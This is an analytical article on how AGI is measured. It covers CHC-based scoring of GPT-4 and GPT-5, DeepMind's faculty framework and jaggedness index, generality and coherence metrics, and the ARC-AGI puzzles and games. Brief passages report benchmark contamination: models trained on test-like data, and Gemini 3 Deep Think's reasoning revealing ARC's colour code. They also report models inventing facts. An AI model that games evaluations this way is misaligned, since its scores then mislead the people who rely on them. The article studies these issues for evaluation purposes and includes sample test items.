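Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory arranges human abilities in three levels. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as induction (working out a rule from examples), associative memory and spatial scanning. The middle level contains broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning and visual processing, each covering several narrow ones. The top level is the general factor. Researchers find these levels by repeating factor analysis, first on correlations between tests to get narrow factors, then on correlations between narrow factors to get broad ones, and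 finally on correlations between broad factors to get the general factor.

The theory combines the work of three psychologists. Raymond Cattell divided intelligence into fluid and crystallised abilities. His student John Horn added other broad abilities but did not believe in a general factor above them. John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of test data and in 1993 published a three-level model with a general factor at the top. Since the late 1990s, publishers have revised almost all the major one-to-one intelligence tests to reflect CHC. Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC the best-validated model of human intelligence, though they refer readers to its critics.

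"A Definition of AGI" takes its ten abilities from the broad level and most of the tests within each ability from the narrow level. It does not use the top level. The AGI score is a plain sum of the ten ability scores, not an estimate of a general factor.

### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

Each ability is worth ten points:

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
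| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Everything from recognising letters to writing essays | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving new problems, planning, working out what others believe | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
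| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge easily and without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Ten of the 30 points GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 came from vision and hearing. GPT-4 had scored zero on both because it could not process images or sound. Of the 43 points GPT-5 still lacked, 22 were in the three kinds of memory.

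The tests for general knowledge are mostly existing exams and benchmarks. To earn the two points for common sense, a model must score above 85% on a benchmark about everyday physical situations and above 80% on one about everyday morality, without using a search engine. There is no partial credit. The science, social science and history tests use Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take for college credit. A top mark in one science earns one point and a top mark in a second earns another, after checks that the model has not memorised the answers. The culture tests include supplying the next word after hearing the opening of "White Christmas".

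On-the-spot reasoning is close to what psychologists call fluid ability. GPT-5 earned full marks for deduction, for planning and for theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows or believes. In a typical planning question, the model has to plan a 14-day itinerary through three cities, given which have direct flights and when the traveller has to meet a friend. GPT-5 earned two of the four points for induction and none for adaptation, the ability to infer an unstated rule from feedback.

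The zero for long-term memory storage reflects how language models work. A model learns by adjusting its parameters during training, and those parameters normally stay fixed after release. What a user tells it goes into the context window, the text available to the model while it answers. That text is gone when a new conversation begins, unless other software has saved it. The tasks for this ability require the model to retain information. A tester might show it a film and ask about the main conflict the following weekend, teach it a new balance sheet format and later ask it to apply the format, or ask it to repeat an address mentioned earlier in the day. Hendrycks and colleagues found no appreciable ability of this kind in either model.

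Hendrycks and colleagues thought in October 2025 that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. In August 2026 their project page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, both of which OpenAI has since superseded. Some of the gaps have probably narrowed. The Wechsler-style tests showed, for example, that Google's models have improved a great deal on picture puzzles since 2025. The published figures are therefore a poor guide to the leading systems of late 2026.

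### What the total depends on

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten abilities equally to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. With equal weights, the total score also depends on how the abilities are divided. Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics are all things people learn at school, and together they supply 29 of GPT-5's 57 points. If they counted as one ability, the scores would fall to 47% for GPT-5 and 19% for GPT-4. CHC theorists treated memory storage and retrieval as one broad ability until a 2018 revision. Merging only those two would raise GPT-5's score to 61%.

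The ranking of the two models is much more robust than their distance from 100%. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead.

A sum also lets strength in one ability offset weakness in another, which fits badly with the paper's account of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose power is limited by its weakest parts. By that reasoning, a system with no long-term memory should lose far more than ten points. They acknowledge that a system could score 90% and still be severely limited by a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores with the total. Other ways of combining the scores penalise unevenness directly.

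The top of the scale doesn't quite match the definition either. Full marks in science, social science and history require the top score in at least six Advanced Placement subjects, which often means beating about 80% of the people who take each exam. Many well-educated adults would fall short. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents someone who has mastered everything in the battery, rather than anyone with a college degree. They did not give the whole battery to a sample of people, so nobody knows what a typical well-educated adult would score. GPT-5's 57% is a share of the available points, so the gap between GPT-5 and such an adult could be smaller than 43 points.

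### A human hierarchy applied to machines

CHC theory describes how abilities vary together among people, and AI models need not follow the same pattern. When Ilić and Gignac tried to fit the human hierarchy to 591 language models, they got a mathematically impossible result. This doesn't invalidate the definition, which concerns whether a machine can do what an educated adult can do. A checklist of human abilities can test that even if the abilities group differently in machines.

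Each test result may support only a narrow conclusion. Two points for induction, like the 2003 program's success with number series, may show only that a model can solve the type of puzzle tested. A tester would need many more tasks of different kinds to conclude that the model is good at induction in general.

Hendrycks and colleagues partly anticipated this and took precautions that make their tests harder to game. They defined the tests as tasks rather than fixed datasets, so testers can adopt better benchmarks as they appear. They usually treat a high score on a dataset as necessary but not sufficient for mastering the task. They also advise testers to reword questions or substitute similar ones, in case a developer trained its model on the originals.

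The drawback is that the score relies on the tester's judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to give different scores and leave readers to decide whose grading is reasonable. The differences could be large. They gave GPT-5 no points for adaptation, which they illustrate with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. In the NeuroCognition study, the ten models, including GPT-5, did best on card sorting. The two studies may have used different versions of the test or different model settings, either of which could change the result. Unless several people score the same model independently, a difference of a few points between two models means little.

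### Tools that compensate for missing abilities

Developers have found ways around many of these weaknesses. A long context window can hold an entire codebase, so a programmer can work with a model for hours even though it will remember nothing the next day. A search engine can supply facts that a model would otherwise get wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. Long contexts are expensive to process, can overload the model's attention, and become impractical when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience. Search finds facts, but it does not give a model a growing memory of its own experience. The researchers suggest that real long-term memory might come from a component that keeps adjusting the model's parameters.

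One could reply that people also rely on notes, calculators and search engines, and that we don't consider accountants less competent for using spreadsheets. If a system with a notebook does everything that a system with internal memory does, users have no reason to care about the difference. The disagreement is therefore partly empirical. If the workarounds are as brittle as Hendrycks and colleagues believe, systems that depend on them should fail on long tasks that people with ordinary memories can finish. Their score does not resolve the disagreement, and their own tests allow search for current affairs but not for common sense.

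### DeepMind's framework

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published an alternative, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). It also lists ten abilities, which it calls faculties. Ryan Burnell, the first author, had earlier led the study that found three factors in 29 language models. The new list draws on factor analysis, laboratory experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models of thought.

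Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is a system's knowledge of its own thinking, such as knowing when it is likely to be wrong. Executive functions help a system pursue its goals, and include planning, suppressing a tempting response and switching strategy. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several basic faculties.

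Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier efforts, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, for covering too little of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with people. They propose a procedure with three stages:

1. Testers give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that no model has trained on them, and should vary in format and difficulty. An independent third party should check both the tasks and the results.
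2. A large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least a high-school education does the same tasks, with the same instructions and the same tools.
3. Testers work out what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentiles, with a margin of error for each and no total.

The percentiles resemble IQ norms, but reporting ten of them separately keeps a weakness in any one faculty visible. A system below the human median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real-world tasks. Burnell and colleagues also describe two stronger profiles, one above the median on all ten faculties and one at the 99th percentile on all ten, but they do not set a threshold for AGI.

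They say that a system with the first of these stronger profiles matches the abilities of at least half the sample. That understates how demanding the profile is, because few people are above the median on every faculty. If scores followed a normal curve and the ten faculties correlated with one another at 0.5, about the usual figure for human tests, only one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten. Hardly anyone would reach the 99th percentile on all ten.

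The paper illustrates its method with three hypothetical profiles and does not profile any real system. Burnell and colleagues present the list as a starting point and say researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to performance in real work.

### Where the two lists differ

| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Separate ability | Part of memory |
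| Reading and writing | One separate ability | Divided between perception and generation |
| Mathematics | Separate ability | No faculty of its own |
| Seeing and hearing | Two abilities | Both mainly within perception |
| Attention | No separate ability | Separate faculty |
| Metacognition | No separate ability | Separate faculty |
| Social skills | Spread across knowledge, vision and reasoning | Separate composite faculty |
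| Speed | Separate ability | Measured alongside the faculties |

DeepMind's list gives less prominence to the things language models do best. GPT-5 earned half of its points from knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, none of which is a separate faculty on that list. GPT-5's overconfidence would count for more under DeepMind's approach, because a model that could not tell when it was wrong might fall below the human median on a whole faculty. Hendrycks and colleagues penalise invented facts mainly within memory retrieval, where avoiding them is worth four points, and also in the one-point test of reading long documents.

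Because the definition scores speed, a slow but otherwise capable system might not qualify as AGI. GPT-5 lost seven points for speed, partly because it was slow with images and sound. Burnell and colleagues agree that speed matters, for example in a self-driving car, but they leave it out of their list of faculties because it also depends on hardware and network connections.

The two groups also disagree about tools. Burnell and colleagues want to test a system as a whole, including any built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose how the parts work and users never use the model on its own. They judge a system by what it achieves, however it does so. A saved record of past conversations could therefore count towards memory, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues regard retrieval from a database as no substitute for long-term memory. GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage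 might therefore rise under Burnell and colleagues' approach without any change to the model.

Burnell and colleagues recognise that counting the software around a model has a drawback, because the model then becomes more intelligent whenever someone improves that software, much as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system is allowed to search the web during a test of historical knowledge, the result reflects its searching rather than its memory. They recommend deciding which tools to allow in each test and giving the human participants the same ones.

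### The contest for missing tests

Burnell and colleagues found few good tests for several of their faculties. DeepMind therefore worked with Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, to launch a contest for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. In the announcement, also titled *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) offered $200,000 in prizes. Entrants could submit tests from 17 March to 16 April.

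One of the winners in the executive-functions track was Turn Bench, a set of simple turn-based games. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by its co-creator zxsimon, describes farm games in which the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that will produce them automatically. The goal changes partway through, and a good player may have to change strategy. In one game, Anthropic's Claude Haiku spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake, then decided it had to finish what it had started and kept building.

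In the battle games, each side has three creatures, and the player has to discover which types beat which. The model Qwen3-30B found an ideal match-up on its third turn but spent about ten more turns checking the alternatives. By the time it committed to a plan, the game had reversed the rules, and the model did not adapt.

Five people tried the battle games and found them trivial. The contrast with the models is suggestive, but five testers are far from the large, representative sample the framework calls for. zxsimon also acknowledges that Turn Bench scores depend on the wording of the prompt as well as on ability, and that the test neither closely resembles real work nor gives stable results when the prompt and context change, though a good test should do at least one of these.

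Another entry in the same track, described in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), tested planning by asking models to schedule employees' shifts. A computer program finds the best possible schedule, and each model gets a score from 0 to 100 by comparison with it. The problems range from 105 to 3,360 shift assignments. The four leading models scored as follows:

| Model | Small problems | Medium | Large |
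|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 100.0 | 98.9 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.7 | 85.4 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.9 | 73.9 | 39.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.1 | 53.6 | 47.6 |

The models' ranking changes with the size of the problem. Claude Opus 4.6 was last of the four on small and medium problems but second on large ones, so a test with only one size would have been misleading about which model plans best. Comparing the models with a perfect schedule does not show how they compare with people, and most people would also do badly if they had to fill thousands of shifts without software.

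Information about the contest's top prizes is less reliable. According to nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion article, one of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. The article also repeats complaints from an online forum that AI had written another winning entry. Even if so, AI authorship alone would not make a test invalid. Showing that a test is valid would require trials with people and comparisons with other tests of the same faculty.

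Burnell and colleagues had warned that a model can give very different answers when a tester repeats a task, a problem that affects tests of every faculty. In November 2026, DeepMind took up this problem with a set of 544 prompts to measure reliability, announced in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026). *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) explains that the exam checks whether models answer simple everyday questions correctly every time. A three-week contest offers $50,000 for finding more tasks that leading models still get wrong. Consistency is a much higher standard than an average score. A model with a 95% chance of answering a question correctly on each independent attempt has only a 77% chance of answering correctly five times in a row.

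## DeepMind's jaggedness index: measuring evenness apart from level

Burnell and colleagues want ten percentiles for every AI system, which would show where it is strong and weak but would not sum up how uneven it is. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), published two months earlier by an overlapping team at Google DeepMind, defines a number for this. Its jaggedness index measures how far a model's strengths and weaknesses depart from the human pattern, whatever the model's average level.

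### The jagged frontier

The term comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026; first a working paper in 2023), which reports an experiment on 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They did realistic assignments without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting. On 18 tasks involved in inventing and launching a product, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked about 25% faster than those without AI.

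Another assignment required the consultants to reconcile a spreadsheet with hints buried in interview notes. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that 84.5% of the consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the introduction. Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary between the two kinds of task a "jagged technological frontier" because tasks that look equally hard to people can fall on either side of it. They chose the second assignment because it lay outside the frontier, so the experiment shows that ordinary consulting work contains such tasks, but not how many.

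*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) traces a related term, "jagged intelligence", to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Researchers have since used "jagged" more broadly. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists several uses, including for larger models that do worse on some benchmarks and for longer reasoning that lowers accuracy. Morris and colleagues use the word when comparing a model's own scores with people's, whereas the consulting experiment measured how AI changed people's work.

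### Levels of AGI

DeepMind had already separated level from breadth in a 2023 grid, which *Levels of AGI* (Morris, 2024) summarised. One axis rates performance, and the other separates narrow systems, which handle one task or a few, from general ones. Fortune (2024) lists the performance levels as emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman. A competent system matches the median skilled adult, an expert one reaches the 90th percentile, and a superhuman one outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, for example, rates very high on performance but is narrow. According to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, even the framework's 2025 update rated general systems no higher than "emerging".

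The grid has no obvious place for a model that is expert at law and poor at puzzles. Morris and colleagues define a general system's level as the standard it reaches across all its abilities, and treat its particular strengths as spikes above that level. The index adds a measure of how uneven the system's abilities are overall.

### How the index works

The first step puts every test on a human scale:

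*z* = (model's score − human mean) / human standard deviation

Any *z* above 3 counts as 3, and any *z* below −3 counts as −3, so that one result far above human level cannot outweigh the others. The index is the standard deviation of a model's *z* values across all the tests. With only two tests, the index is half the gap between the two *z* values.

Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two Google models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a 15-question mathematics contest for strong high-school students, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles.

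| | AIME 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | Average *z* | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human mean (standard deviation) | 6.24 (3.5) | 64.2% (22.8) | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20, *z* = 1.99 | 41%, *z* = −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25, *z* = 2.29 | 75%, *z* = 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better on average and also more even, because it improved much more at puzzles than at mathematics. Morris and colleagues offer these figures only as an illustration, and the result is easy to change.

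The index depends most on which tests are included. If the battery had nine mathematics tests like AIME and one puzzle test, Gemini 2.5 Pro's index would be 0.90, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro's in the table. A battery based on human cognitive abilities might have ten or twenty categories, while one based on practical skills could draw on a European list of about 14,000 skills. Morris and colleagues leave the choice open because developers, users and policymakers have different needs.

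The index also depends on which people serve as the human baseline. The AIME baseline is students good enough to enter the contest, while the ARC-AGI-1 baseline is a broader group. Ordinary adults would solve very few AIME problems, so if they were the baseline, both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics. The indices would then be about 2.0 and 1.3.

Test ceilings also push the index down as models improve. A perfect AIME score is only 2.50 standard deviations above the human mean, so Gemini 2.5 Pro could gain at most 0.5 standard deviations in mathematics, compared with 2.6 on the puzzles. Almost any large improvement would therefore have made its abilities look more even. A model with perfect scores on both tests would still have an index of 0.47, because a perfect puzzle score is only 1.57 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.50 for AIME.

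Individual people are uneven too, which is why Morris and colleagues compare models with the average of many people. If two tests correlate at 0.5, people's indices on them average 0.40. About one person in 15 would be at least as uneven as Gemini 3 Pro, and about one in 400 at least as uneven as Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a long battery with the same correlations, people's indices would average about 0.7, so indices from batteries of different lengths are not comparable.

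Averaging within each test also hides unevenness between similar prompts. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes models that answer one prompt correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to a very similar one. A model that does this on every test could still have an index near zero.

Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to affect employment and safety. They suggest that uneven systems will tend to work alongside people, who can make up for their weaknesses, while smoother ones might replace workers suddenly once they become cheap enough. An uneven system might be dangerous because it has superhuman coding skill without the common sense to use it safely, or less dangerous because it could not carry out a complex plan without human help. These are hypotheses, and because the safety arguments conflict, the index alone would be a poor measure of risk.

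### Generality as success up to a level of difficulty

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, proposed an earlier measure that uses the difficulty of each task instead of a human average. They call a system fully general if it solves every task up to some level of difficulty, even if that level is low.

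For each system, they plot the proportion of tasks it solves, *ψ*(*h*), against difficulty, *h*. Capability, *Ψ*, is the area under this curve. To measure how far successes are scattered towards harder tasks, they also calculate *M*, the area under *h* × *ψ*(*h*). The spread is then:

*S* = √(2*M* − *Ψ*²)

Generality is 1/*S*, so a system with no spread has infinite generality. Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10 and three systems each solve half the tasks:

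| Tasks solved | Capability | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Everything up to difficulty 5, nothing harder | 5 | 0 |
| Half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 |
| Nothing up to difficulty 5, everything harder | 5 | 7.1 |

For the second system, *M* is 25, so the spread is √(50 − 25), or 5. All three systems have the same ordinary average, although only the first system's results can be predicted from the difficulty of a task.

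Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied this to 48 people and 12 simple computer systems that had tried to continue series of letters. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions were highly capable but less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series that followed such progressions but missed easy ones that did not. The 2003 IQ-test program, which also relied on a few standard rules for series, may well have had a similar profile.

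The measure describes one system at a time, whereas a general factor describes a population. The two can come apart completely. Take three imaginary models and three tests that people find about equally hard, scored in per cent:

| Model | Mathematics | Law | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| B | 80 | 70 | 15 |
| C | 90 | 80 | 20 |

Every pair of tests correlates perfectly, and one factor accounts for all the variance. Yet every model fails most of the puzzles, so none is general. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues write that a perfect positive manifold would make every member of the population perfectly general. Their claim holds for single right-or-wrong questions, where a perfect correlation means that each test-taker gets them all right or all wrong, but it doesn't hold for percentage scores like these.

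Conversely, when 496 people solved mazes of varying difficulty, no factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance, but some of the people were very general. Near-copies of a model can distort a factor analysis, but they don't affect any other model's generality if difficulty comes from the tasks themselves and not from the models' success rates.

The weak point is the measure of difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested whether more capable individuals are less general, a version of Spearman's law of diminishing returns, and mostly found no such pattern. But in a set of 419 programs that classify flowers, the correlation between capability and generality was −0.32 under one measure of difficulty and 0.11 under another. Letter series and mazes have features that researchers can count, such as length or number of steps, but it is much harder to put a legal question and a visual puzzle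 on the same scale of difficulty.

A measure of evenness also has to be read together with a measure of level. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), a forerunner of the 2021 paper, gives the extreme case of two systems, one that always fails and one that always succeeds, which are both perfectly regular. Likewise, a model equally bad at everything scores zero on the jaggedness index, as does one equally good at everything.

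### A score that penalises weak spots

Level and evenness can also go into one number. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, does this with the ten ability scores from "A Definition of AGI", replacing their plain average with a family of averages:

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores, and *p* controls how much a high score can make up for a low one. When *p* is 1, *M*ₚ is the ordinary average. As *p* falls towards 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product. When *p* is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which depends most on the low scores. Fourati's final score is the average of *M*ₚ over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

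| Type of average | Scores of 90 and 10 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (*p* = 1) | 50 | 27 | 58 |
| Geometric (*p* = 0) | 30 | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic (*p* = −1) | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourati's final score | 32 | 7 | 24 |

GPT-5's ordinary average here is 58%, one point higher than the total given earlier. The drop to 24% comes mostly from one ability, long-term memory storage, on which GPT-5 scored zero. A zero would make the geometric and harmonic means zero, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny constant.

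This makes the result very sensitive to differences too small for any tester to measure. If GPT-5 had scored 1% on memory storage instead of zero, the formula would give it about 36%. Fourati considers a hypothetical successor that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise identical. Its ordinary average would be 61%, three points higher than GPT-5's, but its final score would be about 55%, more than double GPT-5's actual score.

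The result also depends on which scores the penalty applies to. Fourati keeps the published score for each ability, which is a sum of smaller scores. Taking geometric means of those smaller scores too would cut GPT-5's hearing score from 60% to almost zero, because it recognised speech well but scored zero on rhythm and music.

Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of visual puzzles. Fourati cites these results in support of the 24%, which is closer to them than 58% is. This is weak evidence, since percentages on tests of different difficulty need not match. On 17 ordinary benchmarks, the same formula gave Gemini 3 Pro 67%, only about five points below its plain average of 72%. None of those benchmarks tests whether a model remembers anything after a conversation ends. Fourati accepts that the score is only as good as the tests it is based on and that no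 single number can fully capture general intelligence.

### How much a weakness should count

The right average depends on how tasks combine abilities. Suppose a system succeeds 90% of the time at reasoning and 10% of the time at remembering. If half its tasks need only reasoning and half need only memory, it will complete 50% of them, which is the ordinary average. If every task needs both, and failures are independent, it will complete 9%, which is below even the harmonic mean.

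Real jobs often need several abilities at once. In One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers on the consulting experiment, describes a study in which GPT-4.1 helped to reproduce and update twelve systematic reviews of medical evidence in two days, which would normally take about twelve work-years. The AI could not open supplementary files or email authors for unpublished data. These gaps caused less than 1% of the errors, but a person still had to fill them. Mollick also argues that fixing one such bottleneck can suddenly make a whole system more useful, as better image generation did for making slides. Fourati's formula predicts the same kind of jump for memory.

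But the same example counts against a heavy penalty. The system could not finish the reviews alone, but with people covering its weak spots, they took two days instead of years. A heavy penalty makes sense for judging whether an AI can replace a person entirely, while a lighter one is better for judging how much it can help. Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, observes that people who judge AI by its worst performance tend to reach different conclusions about its progress from those who judge it by its best.

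## The ARC-AGI tests: learning new tasks without relying on knowledge

All the measures so far are based on how well a system performs a set of tasks. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued against this approach because enough training data or hand-written rules can make a program superb at chess or Go without making it any better at learning a new game. The program's score then mostly reflects the developer's effort. Gignac and Szodorai later made a similar distinction between intelligence and achievement, but Chollet also proposed a formula for intelligence and a set of puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI, to test it.

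### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet's formula divides generalisation difficulty by the sum of the learner's priors and experience. Generalisation difficulty is how much of a task's solution the learner has to work out beyond what the examples show. Priors are the relevant knowledge the learner started with, and experience is the relevant information it took in while learning. The formula averages this ratio over all the tasks a system is supposed to handle, giving more weight to the more valuable ones. For example, if two systems reach the same skill on the same task, but one needed 2 units of priors and 3 of experience while the other needed 2 and 98, the first learned 20 times as efficiently because it needed 5 units in total rather than 100.

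Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, because Chollet measured information by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and no general procedure can find that length. ARC-AGI instead tries to keep the denominator of the ratio the same for every test-taker. The puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist and collide, that shapes can be symmetrical and that some things pursue goals. Each puzzle has its own rule and comes with only a few examples.

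Here is a made-up puzzle in the same style, much smaller than most real ones. Each number stands for a colour, and 0 is an empty cell.

```
      Example 1                 Example 2              Test

0 2 0 0     0 0 0 0       0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0       4 0 0 0
0 0 0 0  →  0 0 0 0       0 0 3 0  →  0 0 0 0       0 0 0 0  →  ?
0 0 0 0     0 2 0 0       0 0 0 0     0 0 3 0       5 0 0 0
5 5 5 5     5 5 5 5       5 5 5 5     5 5 5 5       5 5 5 5
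```

In the first example, the 2 might be moving down two rows. The second example rules that out, because the 3 moves down only one. Two rules still fit the examples. The coloured cell either falls until something blocks it or always goes to the third row. In the test, the third row of the 4's column already contains a 5, so the two rules give different answers. Most people would let the 4 fall and rest on top of the 5, in the second row, because they expect solid objects not to pass through each other. That expectation is part of core knowledge, and the examples settle the question only when combined with it. Having seen thousands of other puzzles helps only if one of them had a similar rule.

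That last condition is the weak point of the design, because Chollet's test controls how many examples of each puzzle a system sees, but not what the system saw before the test. A language model might have practised on a million similar puzzles. The formula would include that practice as experience, but the test score would not be adjusted for it.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

AI systems did poorly on the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, for about five years. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, describes this history. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models larger barely helped. In 2024, the best contest result rose to 53.5% through test-time training, in which a model adjusts its parameters using a puzzle's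 examples before answering. That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computation.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It has the same format but needs more steps of reasoning, and people take about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for the first version. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), that year's winning entry scored 24% and cost $0.20 per puzzle. Contest entries must run on modest hardware, and commercial models did much better without that limit. By the end of December, the start-up Poetiq had reached 75% on the public puzzles with GPT-5.2, at just under $8 per puzzle, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

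A year later, contest entries had exceeded that figure too. Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 contest with 91.25% on hidden puzzles, according to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85%, the threshold for the grand prize. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. In this entry, several copies of an open model each wrote and tested small programs for transforming the grids, and another component inspected the solutions and revised the answers. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices in design and training rather than any one technique.

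Human-level performance on these puzzles is not clearly defined. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* notes that two people scored 97% and 98% on the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, while 1,729 online workers averaged 64% on the public evaluation set. For ARC-AGI-2, about nine or ten people tried each puzzle, and the organisers kept it if at least two of them solved it within two attempts. The statement that people can solve 100% of the puzzles is therefore true of the group as a whole, not of each person in it. If exactly two in ten people had solved each puzzle, the average person would have scored 20%.

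The ARC Prize Foundation does not think the rise in AI scores is all due to better reasoning. It says a developer could get round the test's design by repeatedly having a model invent and solve new puzzles, checking the solutions automatically and training the model on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, little in the hidden ones would be new to the model. The foundation believes that something like this has happened, on purpose or by accident. Its evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the code ARC uses. The model's training data clearly included ARC puzzles, but the colour code doesn't show how much this raised its score.

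### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The game changes only when the player acts. The player gets no instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones require the player to combine what they have learned so far.

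An in-house studio designed the games to be new. They contain no letters, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go". To check that two games differed, the designers tested whether one program less than half as long as two separate solutions could solve both. They also aimed for levels that random play would solve at most once in 10,000 tries.

There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for the contest. *Schema* (2026) counts 183 levels in the public set. The hidden games are harder and mostly use different mechanics. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the organisers kept it only if at least two finished every level.

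The score measures efficiency as well as success. For each level a model completes, the scorers divide the number of actions a typical successful person needed by the number the model needed, and square the result. A model that takes twice as many actions as a person scores 25% for that level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with six levels, the weights run from 1 to 6 and add up to 21. A model that finished only the first four levels at human efficiency would score 10/21, or 48%. If it took twice as many actions as a person on those levels, it would score 12%.

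A low score can therefore mean either that a model finished few levels or that it took many more actions than people did. A model that finished every level of every game but took three times as many actions as people would score 11%. One that played perfectly but finished only the first two levels of each six-level game would score about the same (14%).

The test measures efficiency by counting only actions, so a model can simulate thousands of possible moves between actions without penalty. This suits Chollet's definition, which concerns how much experience a learner needs, but it leaves out a large difference in how much computation models and people use.

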